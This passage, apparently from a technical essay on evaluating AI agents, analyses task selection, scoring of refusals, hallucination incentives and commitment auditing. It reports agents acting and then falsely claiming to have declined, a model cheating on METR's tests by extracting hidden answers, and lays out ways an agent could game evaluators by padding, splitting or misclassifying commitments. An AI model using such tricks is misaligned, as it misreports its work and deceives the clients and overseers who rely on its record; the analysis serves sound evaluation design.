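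In the simplest version, each result is the sum of the candidate's ability and random noise. The evaluator sees either one random result or the best of k results, and knows which. Picking the best raises the result on average, but an evaluator who knows k can correct for that by requiring a higher score. The best result lets the evaluator judge ability more accurately if its noise varies less than the noise in a single random result.

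The answer depends on how the noise is distributed. The table shows the standard deviation of the noise in the best result, scaled so that a single random result has a standard deviation of 1.

| Size of the batch (k) | Normal noise | Exponential noise | Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 1.24 | 1.00 |

With normal (bell-curve) noise, very lucky results are rare. The best of ten results tends to fall within a narrow range, so the evaluator learns more from it than from a random result. Exponential noise produces very lucky results more often, so the best of ten varies more and the evaluator learns less.

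Gumbel noise is the borderline case. If F(x) is the probability that the noise in one result is below x, the probability that all k are below x is F(x) to the power of k. For Gumbel noise,

F(x) = e^(−e^(−x))

and raising this to the power of k gives F(x − log k). The whole curve moves up by log k without changing shape, so an evaluator who knows k learns exactly as much as from a random result.

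Di Tillio and colleagues proved that this is the only such case. A larger batch always helps if the logarithm of −log F is concave, as it is for normal noise, and always harms if it is convex, as it is for exponential noise. Here, helping means that the evaluator does at least as well in every decision where a better candidate justifies a more favourable action. The findings for normal and exponential noise also hold when the evaluator sees the best several results instead of only the best one. With normal noise, the evaluator would learn the candidate's ability exactly if the batch could grow without limit, but progress is slow, and the standard deviation is still about 0.35 with a batch of 1,000.

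The theorem doesn't support every kind of selection. Di Tillio and colleagues also studied truncation, where the evaluator sees only results above a fixed bar. When noise is normally distributed, truncation harms the evaluator, because the visible results are all good and strong and weak candidates look more alike. When an agent accepts every task on which it expects to do well enough, its selection is closer to truncation than to picking the best of a fixed batch.

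Even when the noise is normally distributed, the evaluator must know the batch size. The best of ten results is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the candidate's ability. An evaluator who treats it as a random result will overrate the candidate by that much, and one who wrongly suspects selection will underrate an honest candidate. In a marketplace, the client often doesn't know how many tasks an agent considered before choosing one.

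### One pass-or-fail task picked from k

Many agent tasks end in either success or failure. The theorem assumes results on a continuous scale, so it doesn't cover them directly, but the calculation is simple. Suppose an agent has a chance p of being able to complete each task, independently of the others. It sees k tasks, knows which ones it can complete and picks one of those if there are any. The evaluator then sees a success with probability

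1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose agent A can complete 30% of hard tasks and agent B can complete 70%. If each is offered five hard tasks drawn at random and picks one it can complete whenever there is one, A succeeds 83% of the time and B almost always.

Suppose a client wants to hire B and avoid A. The client thinks a candidate is equally likely to be either, and hires it if it completes the task. The middle column below shows how often the client decides wrongly. The last column repeats the calculation for two agents on much harder tasks, where the better agent completes 10% and the worse one 2%.

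| Tasks to choose from | Wrong decisions, 70% against 30% | Wrong decisions, 10% against 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 46% |
| 2 | 30% | 42% |
| 5 | 42% | 34% |
| 10 | 49% | 27% |
| 20 | 50% | 23% |

Letting agents choose their tasks makes the first test useless, because both agents nearly always find one they can complete. It improves the second test, because both agents usually fail a single random task, but the better agent is much more likely to find one it can complete among twenty. (With far larger batches, both agents would nearly always succeed on the second test too.) An evaluator who wants to let agents choose should therefore use tasks that the agents usually fail.

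As k grows, the evaluator learns less from a success and more from a failure. If the candidate passes a test on one random hard task, the chance that it is B rises from 50% to 70%. If it picked the task from five, the chance rises only to 55%, so a client who doesn't know about the other four tasks would be much too confident that the candidate is B. If the candidate fails a task it picked from five, the chance that it is A is about 99%.

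These figures assume perfect self-knowledge, which current agents don't have. With two tasks to choose from, the chance of a success is

p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUROC

if the agent picks the task to which it gives the higher chance. With an AUROC of 0.64, as Kaddour and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 4.5 across a whole set of tasks, A's success rate on hard tasks rises from 30% to only 36%, compared with 51% under perfect self-knowledge. The evaluator would therefore have to know both the number of tasks and how well the agent can judge them.

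### Evaluators in the laboratory

Evaluators may not adjust correctly for selection even when they know about it. *Persuasion Bias in Science* tested a related, earlier model by Di Tillio and colleagues in a laboratory experiment. One participant played a researcher who could use private information to manipulate the choice of a sample, and another played an evaluator who decided whether to approve the result.

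In the experiment, the researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly. In theory, the researcher is sometimes worse off when manipulation is possible, because a sensible evaluator becomes more suspicious, but in practice the researcher always benefited.

The effect on evaluators matched the theory more closely. Evaluators who leaned towards approval or were roughly neutral benefited when manipulation was possible, while those who leaned against approval lost. A client that rejects agents unless the evidence is strong, for instance because failures are expensive, may therefore have more to lose from self-chosen evidence than one that is willing to try most agents. The experiment had people make approval decisions in a stylised game, so it is only indirect evidence about clients who hire AI agents.

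### Choose, then attempt everything

The best test for AI agents would be a version of the chemistry experiment. Ten agents with different strengths could each see 400 unpublished tasks in batches of five and pick one task from every batch. Fresh copies of each agent, with no record of its choices, would then attempt each of the 400 tasks three times. This would take 12,000 runs and cost about $39,000, based on the median cost per task that Ndzomga reports for software repairs.

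The researchers would hide each agent's results on the tasks it had not picked and estimate its reliability from the rest. They could use the plain success rate, the Rasch model, a model with a second trait for choice, and an outside estimate of difficulty based on the task descriptions. They would then compare each estimate, and the ranking of agents it produces, with the complete results. This experiment would collect results on all the unpicked tasks once, whereas forced draws collect results on a small random sample of them during live work.

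The agents' instructions should vary too. Some copies would choose with nothing at stake, while others would be told that clients will see only their results on the tasks they pick. An adjustment that works in the first group but fails in the second would be of little use in a marketplace. Varying the batch size would show whether the agents' success rates rise as the formula above predicts, and how much imperfect self-knowledge reduces the effect.

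Many benchmarks already have complete results for a range of agents, so researchers could run a simpler version now by just asking those agents which tasks they would choose. But the agents may have seen the published tasks during training, so their choices might reflect familiarity with the tasks more than knowledge of their own abilities.

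## How to score an agent that may decline

An evaluator who lets an agent decline tasks has to decide how many points a refusal earns. Counting a refusal as a failure gives the agent a reason to attempt everything, while leaving it out of the score gives the agent a reason to attempt only what it is sure to complete. Most scoring rules fall between these two, and the number of points chosen can also affect which of two agents ranks higher.

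### Points for success and failure

Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure costs L points and declining earns nothing. An agent with a chance p of completing a task expects to earn

p − L(1 − p)

points by attempting it. This is more than zero when

p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of L = 3, the agent should attempt a task only if its chance of success is above 75%. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. With no penalty, the agent should attempt every task.

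Agent A from the earlier example completes 95% of the 60 easy tasks and 30% of the 40 hard ones, while agent B completes 80% and 70%. The table shows which tasks each agent would attempt if it maximized its expected score, and what that score would be.

| Penalty L | Threshold | A attempts | A's score | B attempts | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Everything | 69 | Everything | 76 |
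| 1 | 50% | Easy tasks | 54 | Everything | 52 |
| 3 | 75% | Easy tasks | 48 | Easy tasks | 12 |
| 9 | 90% | Easy tasks | 30 | Nothing | 0 |

B leads when there is no penalty for failure, and A leads once the penalty is above about 0.9. Each ranking is correct for some clients. An airline that loses three times as much from a botched refund as it gains from a good one is better off with A, although B is more reliable over the whole pool. The score therefore measures how useful an agent is at a given penalty, and a client with a different penalty can't rely on it.

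### A fee for declining

Declining also costs the client something if its staff then have to do the task. The evaluator can include this cost by charging the agent a fee of d points for each refusal. Attempting a task is then better than declining when p − L(1 − p) is greater than −d, which gives

p > (L − d) / (1 + L)

With L = 3 and a fee of 1 point for declining a task, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%. Agent A has a 30% chance of success on hard tasks, so it attempts them only if the fee exceeds 1.8 points. It then loses an average of 1.8 points on each one, or 72 points on all 40, and its total score falls from 48 to −24. If the penalty reflects the client's loss from a failure, the client loses as much as A does. A fee this high makes sense only if the client loses that much when an agent declines a task.

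When every agent faces the same tasks, a fee ranks agents in the same way as a smaller penalty for failure would. Adding d to every result and dividing by 1 + d gives 1 point for a success, 0 for a refusal and a penalty of

(L − d) / (1 + d)

for a failure. A penalty of 3 with a fee of 1 is therefore equivalent to a penalty of 1 with no fee. A scores 8 and B scores 4 under the first rule, compared with 54 and 52 under the second. The numbers look very different, but they produce the same choices and the same order.

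Rules of this kind are much older than AI agents. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, studied machines that read printed characters. He gave each possible decision a cost and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. He also considered minimising errors for a fixed rejection rate, which resembles a coverage quota. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rejection rule and the general relation between errors and rejections. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2023) summarises the rule as abstaining when the expected cost of a guess is greater than the cost of rejecting.

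The points above follow the same rule. Compared with a success, a failure costs the agent 1 + L points and a refusal costs 1 + d, so it should decline when

(1 − p)(1 + L) > 1 + d

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of data. This is a serious limitation for AI agents, since they often overestimate their chances of success. A client with past results could set a separate threshold for each kind of work, such as a stated chance of 95% for refunds but only 80% for seat changes.

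### The risk-coverage curve

The risk-coverage curve shows how an agent would perform at every level of caution, whereas a score based on one penalty describes its performance at only one. To draw the curve, the evaluator needs a result and a stated chance of success for every task. The evaluator ranks the tasks from the highest stated chance to the lowest, then calculates the failure rate for the first task alone, for the first two, and so on to the end. Coverage is the share of tasks included so far, and selective risk is the failure rate among them, which equals one minus the selective success rate.

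The table does this for the five tasks used earlier to explain discrimination. The last column gives the same failures as a share of all five tasks.

| Lowest stated chance included | Result of that task | Coverage | Selective risk | Failures as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Completed | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | Completed | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% | Failed | 60% | 33% | 20% |
| 60% | Completed | 80% | 25% | 20% |
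| 50% | Failed | 100% | 40% | 40% |

An agent that declines more tasks usually has a lower selective risk. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes that this strong dependence has led researchers to look for measures that account for both risk and coverage, the share of tasks attempted. The most common is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages selective risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower AURC is better.

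*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that this average gives far too much weight to failures on tasks where the system was very confident. If the system fails only on the task it ranked first for confidence, the selective risk is 100% at the first point, 50% at the second and 33% at the third. With 100 tasks, a failure on the first-ranked task adds about seven times as much to the average as a failure on the fiftieth.

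A system can get worse and still have a better AURC. In one comparison, on a set of small photographs called CIFAR-10, the first system recognised more images correctly and was better at ranking its answers by confidence, but the second had the better AURC. A few confident failures out of 446 caused most of the difference, and those images were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Agent benchmarks also contain errors, so a few faulty answer keys could distort an agent's AURC in the same way.

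Traub and colleagues propose replacing selective risk with the measure in the last column of the table, which they call generalised risk. It is the share of all tasks that the system both accepts and fails. The area under this new curve (AUGRC) is

(1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

where a is the success rate on all the tasks. The five tasks have a success rate of 0.6 and an AUROC of 5/6, so the result is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. It always improves when either the success rate or the AUROC rises and the other stays the same. A failure in first place out of 100 now counts only about twice as much as one in fiftieth place.

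Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six datasets. The top three changed on five of the datasets when they used AUGRC instead of AURC.

The new measure still averages over levels of coverage that a client may not care about. Suppose A and B both rank every easy task above every hard one. A's AUGRC is 0.077 and B's is 0.108, so A looks better, even though B completes more of the full pool. A has a lower failure rate at every coverage below 82.5%, and B has a lower one above that. An airline that needs an agent to handle every request should therefore compare failure rates at full coverage instead of areas. Traub and colleagues also consider the risk at a fixed coverage, such as 70%, useful for a particular application, and suggest measuring only part of the area when some coverage levels are irrelevant.

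The whole curve is also difficult to draw for agents, because the evaluator needs results on every task. If an agent actually declines 40 of 100 tasks, the evaluator can draw the curve only up to 60% coverage. The evaluator can fill in the rest by testing the agent on copies of the declined tasks or by using forced draws.

### Do benchmarks reward guessing?

Since 2025, much of the debate about scoring refusals has concerned hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models sometimes make. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that these persist partly because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, declining never raises a model's expected score, however unsure the model is, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical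 one that admits when it doesn't know.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks. Nine of them, including the software repair benchmark SWE-bench, grade answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for declining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades each answer on a scale, but "I don't know" may still get a lower mark than a fair answer that includes a hallucination.

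Some human exams have dealt with this by taking off points for wrong answers, including India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same in the main AI benchmarks and telling the model the rule. Each question would state a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. This is the formula for L above, solved for the penalty, so thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% require penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

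"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes changing existing benchmarks because a separate test for hallucinations would have little influence if the best-known leaderboards still rewarded guessing. It also argues that hiding the penalty for wrong answers is unfair to models, since the right amount of caution depends on the size of the penalty. If every question states how confident a model should be before answering, one model can be the best at every confidence threshold.

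*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two of OpenAI's own models on SimpleQA, the short factual questions described earlier. o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declines often and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower. When the instructions state how errors affect the score, GPT-5-mini becomes more accurate than o4-mini.

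The researchers then tested whether the usual scoring would discourage a developer from adding a simple safeguard. Each of four models answered every question twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and declined if they didn't. The table shows the results when the question didn't mention a scoring rule. The error rates follow from the scores the 2026 paper reports with and without a penalty.

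| | Correct | Correct with the check | Wrong | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check reduced the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out. But for GPT-5, it cut wrong answers by 30 percentage points and correct ones by 7. With a penalty of 1 point for each error, the check raises GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 per question. All four models would score higher with the check at any penalty above about half a point.

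Without the check, telling the models about a penalty of 1 also raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models were still not cautious enough. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check and would have done better by declining every question.

The experiment shows what different scores reward, but not whether developers would build more careful models if the leaderboards changed. OpenAI's plain-language account, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that evaluations set the wrong incentives but do not directly cause hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not adjust for cost, and the check requires at least two answers and a comparison for every question.

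The researchers acknowledge that stating the scoring rule makes a test less like ordinary use, since users rarely tell a model how confident it should be. A model could also learn to be careful only when the prompt mentions penalties. An evaluator could include some questions that state no rule and score them by the likely harm from an error, but people may disagree about how large that harm is. Even sorting answers into correct, wrong and declined leaves out useful replies such as a hedged guess or a request for more details.

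### When an agent should stop

An agent may do damage before it declines a task. It might cancel a customer's flight, find that no other flight suits them, and then report that it can't make the booking. A grader that sees only the final message could count this as a harmless refusal.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that also checks what the agent did. The benchmark contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and either decline the other or ask for clarification. The two tasks differ in a single detail, such as a missing instruction, a broken tool or a conflict between two records. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that decides at random whether to act has an expected score of at most 25%.

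None of the 17 models reached 60%. On average, they handled 80.6% of the first kind of task correctly but only 59.1% of the second. The two best models had almost the same overall score but very different habits:

| | Pairs passed | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 90.5% | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 76.5% | 79.0% |

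The better model for a client depends on how often a task calls for a refusal and how much harm a wrong action does. Half the benchmark's tasks call for a refusal. If only 5% of an airline's requests did, then out of every 1,000 requests, Claude would mishandle about 133 more than the other model among those it should carry out, and make about 7 fewer mistakes among those it should decline. Claude would be the better choice only if each of those 7 mistakes did about 20 times as much harm as mishandling a request it should carry out.

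Liu and colleagues also sorted the results on the tasks that agents should have declined:

- In 59.9% of cases, the agent declined correctly.
- In 19.7%, it went ahead and did not refuse.
- In 17.8%, it held back from the critical action but never explained that it was declining.
- In 2.6%, or 115 cases, it took the action and then claimed to have declined.

The last group is small but the most dangerous, because the user believes nothing has happened. It made up about one in ten of GPT-5.1's results on tasks that involved changing something. An evaluator should therefore treat a refusal after an irreversible action as a failure. Silent halts are harder to classify, since they do no direct harm but leave the client unaware that the task needs attention. Giving them partial credit hardly changed the ranking of models.

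Agents often had the information they needed to stop. When the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it in a tool's output. Three models tried to transfer $5 million in a simulated bank, and only a lack of funds prevented the payment. According to Liu and colleagues, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that scoring agents only on completed tasks makes agents too compliant. They propose a check that blocks an action when the agent lacks instructions, evidence or authority, then asks for clarification or passes the task to someone else.

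The benchmark has some weaknesses. Software generated the tasks, although three people who reviewed a sample of 100 pairs judged 94% to 98% of them well designed. Each model attempted each task only once, and GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, judged the replies. Any agent should decline these tasks, so the results don't show how well an agent recognises work that it can't do but another agent could.

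### Runs that the evaluator leaves out

Excluding some of an agent's attempts from its score can create the same problem as letting it decline tasks. Suppose an agent completes 50 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 30 and cheats on 20 by exploiting a flaw in the test. Its success rate is 50% if the cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 62.5% if the evaluator discards those 20 attempts. Discarding them lets the agent's behaviour determine which tasks count.

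METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had to make this choice in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

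| How METR counts the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

These differences are much larger than in the invented example because the estimate depends heavily on a few long tasks. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of those tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the test were designed to take 16 hours or more. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of what the model can do.

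Counting cheating as failure is the most defensible choice for a reliability score, because the agent has not completed the task as required. In a test for a dangerous ability, it may underestimate the model, since a model that cheated might have been able to finish the task honestly. Discarding attempts that involve cheating is reasonable only if they resemble the rest, which is unlikely when a model cheats mostly on tasks it finds difficult.

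### How an agent can exploit each rule

An agent judged by its selective success rate can raise its score by declining any task on which its chance of success is below that rate. If its chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, attempting only tasks above 50% gives it a rate of 75%. Declining everything below 75% then raises the rate to 87.5%, and repeating this step eventually leaves the agent attempting almost nothing.

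A coverage quota limits this by requiring the agent to attempt a minimum share of the pool. But the agent will fill the quota with the easiest tasks. The table shows A's and B's success rates on the tasks they attempt if both fill their quotas this way.

| Coverage quota | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 80% |
| 70% | 86% | 79% |
| 80% | 79% | 78% |
| 90% | 73% | 77% |
| 100% | 69% | 76% |

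B ranks first only when the quota is above 82.5%, and a quota that high leaves the agents little choice of tasks. Setting a separate quota for each kind of task works better. If both agents have to attempt 70% of the easy tasks and 70% of the hard ones, A scores 69% and B scores 76%, which matches their reliability over the whole pool. An agent could still pick the easiest tasks within each group, so the result depends on how well the evaluator has sorted the tasks by difficulty.

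The evaluator also has to fix the pool of tasks in advance. If A could add 40 trivial requests to the original 100, it could attempt only those and the 60 easy tasks, reach 71% coverage and raise its success rate to 97%.

Penalties for failure and fees for declining remove the need for a quota, but a high fee encourages guessing. With a failure penalty of L = 3 and a fee of 2.5, an agent should attempt any task with more than a 12.5% chance of success. If the fee is higher than the penalty, the agent scores better by submitting worthless work than by declining.

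Worthless work can pay even at a low fee if the evaluator misses some failures. Suppose the evaluator detects a failure with probability v and otherwise counts it as a success. An agent that knows it will fail expects 1 − v(1 + L) points for submitting something anyway, and −d for declining. It declines honestly only if

v ≥ (1 + d) / (1 + L)

With L = 3, the evaluator has to catch a quarter of failures when there is no penalty for declining, half when the penalty is 1, and three quarters when it is 2. An evaluator who penalizes declining therefore has to check the work more carefully. Paying for skipped questions, as in Shah and Zhou's rule for data labellers, has the opposite effect and rewards workers who skip everything.

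### What to publish

An evaluator should always publish an agent's coverage, its success rate on the tasks it attempted and the share of the whole pool it completed. The third figure is the product of the first two, but printing it makes a cautious agent's unfinished work easy to see. GPT-5's results show why all three are useful:

| | Coverage | Success on attempts | Success over the whole pool |
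|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 53% | 49% |
| GPT-5 with the check | 56% | 75% | 42% |

The check looks like a large improvement in the second column and a loss in the third. A client can use the figures to apply its own penalty for failure:

score per task = success over the pool − L × (coverage − success over the pool)

With a penalty of L = 3, GPT-5 scores −0.83 per question without the check and about zero with it. GPT-5 gave these answers without knowing about the penalty, and might have declined more often if it had known. The evaluator should therefore also publish the points for success, failure and declining, and state whether the agent knew them.

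The success rate over the whole pool counts every declined task as unfinished, so it may be lower than the agent's reliability. An evaluator with forced draws can also publish an estimate of reliability with its margin of error. If the evaluator excluded any attempts, the report should give their number and the reason, and show the score with those attempts counted first as failures and then as successes.

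## Can an agent dilute random enforcement with easy commitments?

Under random enforcement, the agent writes the list of commitments that the lottery draws from. It can add commitments that it is certain to keep, which is called padding. If the evaluator checks a fixed number of commitments, each easy one added makes the lottery less likely to select a broken one and raises the share that the agent appears to keep.

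### The arithmetic of padding

Suppose an agent declares 20 commitments and will break 10 of them. The evaluator draws five. The chance that all five come from the 10 kept commitments is the number of ways to pick five from 10, divided by the number of ways to pick five from 20:

252 / 15,504 = 1.6%

The agent then adds 180 trivial commitments, such as confirming that it received a customer's message. It still breaks the same 10 promises.

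| List | Checks | Chance that no broken promise is drawn | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 commitments | 5 | 1.6% | 50% |
| 20 plus 180 trivial ones | 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 20 plus 180 trivial ones | 50 | 5% | 95% |

With five checks, the chance that any given commitment is checked falls from 25% to 2.5%. If the penalty is $8, breaking a commitment costs the agent an average of 20 cents instead of $2. Commitments are then worth making at a lower chance of success, so the agent can also profit from committing to tasks that it will probably fail.

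The number of trivial commitments an agent needs depends on the record it wants. To appear to keep a share t of its promises, it needs a list of length

number of broken promises / (1 − t)

An agent that has broken 10 promises needs 50 commitments in total to have kept 80% of them, 200 to have kept 95% and 1,000 to have kept 99%. A person might find it tedious to write and keep hundreds of trivial promises, but software can do it easily.

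The evaluator can counter this by randomly checking a fixed share of the list. Checking a quarter of the padded list restores each promise's 25% chance of being checked, and the agent escapes detection only about 5% of the time. But the evaluator now has to make 50 checks instead of five. If each check costs $4, the bill rises from $20 to $200, and the agent can raise it further by adding more promises. The agent's average score also stays inflated, since about 95% of the checked promises will be kept.

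### Drawing in proportion to stakes

Financial auditors have a similar problem when a company has a few large accounts and many small ones. The External Reporting Board's *ISA (NZ) 530 Audit Sampling* (2011), New Zealand's version of an international auditing standard, describes value-weighted selection as one solution. The auditor treats every dollar as a separate unit, draws dollars at random and examines the accounts that contain them. This method, called monetary unit sampling, makes a $10,000 balance 100 times as likely to be drawn as a $100 balance. According to an EU regulation on EUR-Lex, public audit authorities have used both this method and equal-probability sampling.

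Suppose the original 20 commitments are worth $100 each and the 180 trivial ones $1 each. The whole list is worth $2,180, of which $1,180 belongs to commitments that the agent keeps. The chance that five random dollars all come from those commitments is

(1,180 / 2,180)^5 = 4.6%

Without padding, it would be 3.1%. This is more than 1.6% because two of the dollars can come from the same commitment. Padding also has little effect on the agent's record if the evaluator weights commitments by value, since the share kept rises only from 50% to 54%.

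This defence fails if the agent can misstate the stakes. If it lists the 10 commitments it will break at $1 each, it escapes 96% of the time, more often than it would by padding the list under a plain lottery. Even without the 180 trivial promises, it would escape 95% of the time. An item with a stated value of zero would never be drawn. ciferi's *What is monetary unit sampling?*, an online guide to auditing, also points out this weakness.

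The client should therefore set the stakes, for example by using the price of the job or the size of the refund. If the agent must state them, the client can tie the agent's payment to that figure, so that listing a $100 job at $1 costs the agent $99.

Even real payments can be misleading if an agent's operator is secretly also its client. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied 66 million payments by AI agents for online services, with a median value of one cent. An operator can create false buyers to pay its own service, losing only the transaction fees. This lets it manipulate rankings that count customers. It can also manipulate a ranking based on how much money was spent by customers who share a supplier with the buyer, by having a false buyer make a tiny payment to the shared supplier and a large one to the operator's own service.

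Ramji and colleagues at the payments company Circle instead follow chains of payments that start with suppliers the buyer already uses. False customers have to spend real money with those suppliers to gain a high rating. In simulated attacks on the ratings of 813 buyers, manipulation cost 20% of those buyers' total spending, about 23 times as much as under a standard recommendation method. An evaluator of commitments needs a similar safeguard, such as counting only jobs from clients it knows to be independent.

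### Splitting and bundling

An agent can also pad its list without committing to any extra work. If it splits each of the 10 jobs it will complete into 19 small steps, it has 190 kept commitments and 10 broken ones. Five random draws again miss every broken commitment 77% of the time, and the agent appears to keep 95% of its commitments.

The agent can also combine the jobs it will fail. If it puts all 10 into a single commitment, its list has only 11 entries, and five draws miss the broken one 55% of the time. It appears to have kept 10 of its 11 commitments, or 91%.

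Drawing in proportion to stakes prevents both tricks, provided the stakes of the parts add up to the stake of the whole. The failed jobs still account for half the total value, however the agent groups them. But an agent could split a job and promise only the easy part, such as finding a flight but not paying for it, so the client has to define each commitment by the finished result it needs.

### Separate draws by difficulty

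A commitment's value doesn't measure its difficulty. An airline may have 180 routine refunds of $100 each that any agent could settle. If the agent adds those to its list, drawing commitments in proportion to their value won't stop the refunds from diluting enforcement.

The evaluator can instead sort commitments into classes and draw from each separately. If it draws five of the 20 hard commitments and five of the 180 trivial ones, the agent's chance of hiding every broken commitment is again 1.6%. The evaluator should also publish a separate result for each class, which here would be about 50% for hard work and 100% for trivial work. The External Reporting Board's standard likewise lets auditors apply results from one class of items only to that class.

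The classes may need to reflect the kind of work as well as its value or difficulty. *ReputationPro* (2013), a study of trust in online shopping, notes that sellers can build a reputation in one product category and use it in another. Similarly, an agent could use a good record on seat changes to gain trust in handling refunds.

An agent can best counter separate draws by getting its tasks misclassified. If 30 of the trivial tasks look hard, the hard class contains 50 commitments, of which the agent breaks 10. Five draws from this class miss all 10 broken commitments 31% of the time, and the agent appears to keep 80% of its hard commitments. If the agent instead gets its 10 broken commitments classed as easy, its record on hard tasks would be perfect, and five draws from the easy class would miss all 10 of them 76% of the time.

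Tasks that look hard but aren't may be common. A customer's long, angry complaint might need only a standard refund, and a software bug that affects many files might have a one-line fix. A task may also be easy because the agent saw its solution during training. An outside program that estimates difficulty from the description, like the one Ge and colleagues built, could rate all of these tasks as hard.

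### Weighting by a reference agent's results

The evaluator could measure difficulty more directly by running another agent on the same tasks and weighting each commitment by how often that agent fails. If this reference agent completes 99% of the trivial tasks and 50% of the hard ones, the weights are 0.01 and 0.5. The 180 trivial commitments have a total weight of 1.8, compared with 10 for the 20 hard ones. If the evaluator draws five commitments with probability proportional to weight, it misses every broken one about 6% of the time. The weighted share of commitments kept is 58%.

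The agent can respond by choosing tasks that are hard for the reference agent and easy for itself. If it chose 40 tasks that it always completes and the reference agent fails half the time, it would escape 40% of the time and appear to keep 83% of its promises. Part of that record may be deserved, because clients benefit from an agent that can do what others can't, but not if the reference agent lacked a tool that every working agent would have, or if the agent already knew the answers. Using several reference agents, and taking the lowest failure rate among them for each task, would correct some of these overstated difficulties.

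Measuring the weights is also expensive. Three runs on each of 200 tasks would cost about $2,000 at the median price Ndzomga reports for software repairs, so checking more of the commitments might be cheaper. Three runs are also too few, because a reference agent that completes a task 70% of the time will succeed in all three 34% of the time, which would give a fairly hard task a weight of zero. The evaluator could instead use average results for groups of similar tasks, and give every commitment a minimum weight so that none is exempt from checking.

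### Caps and filing fees

Limiting the length of the list reduces padding but doesn't stop it. If the agent may declare 40 commitments, it can add 20 trivial ones to the original 20. Five checks then find none of the broken promises 22% of the time, and the apparent rate of kept promises is 75%. A limit of 20 prevents the agent from adding any, but it could replace the 10 hard promises it would have kept with trivial ones. Its record would look the same, and it would do less useful work. A strict limit also prevents an honest agent from promising everything it can do.

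A filing fee makes each extra promise cost something. With five checks, 10 broken promises and a penalty of $8, the agent's expected penalty is

5 × 10 × $8 / length of the list

or $20 for a list of 20 and $2 for a list of 200. The first trivial commitment saves the agent 95 cents, but the 180th saves only about one cent. With a fee of 10 cents, the agent does best by adding 43 trivial promises, and each broken one then has an 8% chance of being drawn. A fee of $1 stops this kind of padding altogether. But it also cancels the $1 credit that gave the agent a reason to declare anything in the earlier example of random enforcement, so the evaluator would have to pay a larger credit for hard commitments only.

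The fee has to grow with the penalty and with the number of promises the agent plans to break, a number the evaluator doesn't know. Agents may also be willing to pay for a better average even if it doesn't reduce their penalties. Very small fees are unlikely to discourage them. Ramji and colleagues cite an estimate that manipulating the median reputation in active markets for agent services costs only $0.0027.

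The evaluator could instead use the fees to pay for checks. If a check costs $4 and the evaluator wants to draw a quarter of the list, a fee of $1 per commitment covers the cost. The fees from the 180 trivial promises would then cover the 45 extra checks they require. This protects the inclusion probability at no cost to the evaluator, who would still need weights or classes to correct the inflated average.

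### What trading agents promised

The evaluator can also exclude promises that can't fail. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) adopted this rule in *FIDES-Live*, which examined the promises of trading agents. They ran ten language models, each with a simulated $10,000 account, on real cryptocurrency prices from 30 September to 7 October 2026. In each round, a model could propose trades and could also promise that, immediately afterwards, it would hold at least a certain share of the account in cash, or no more than a certain share in any one asset.

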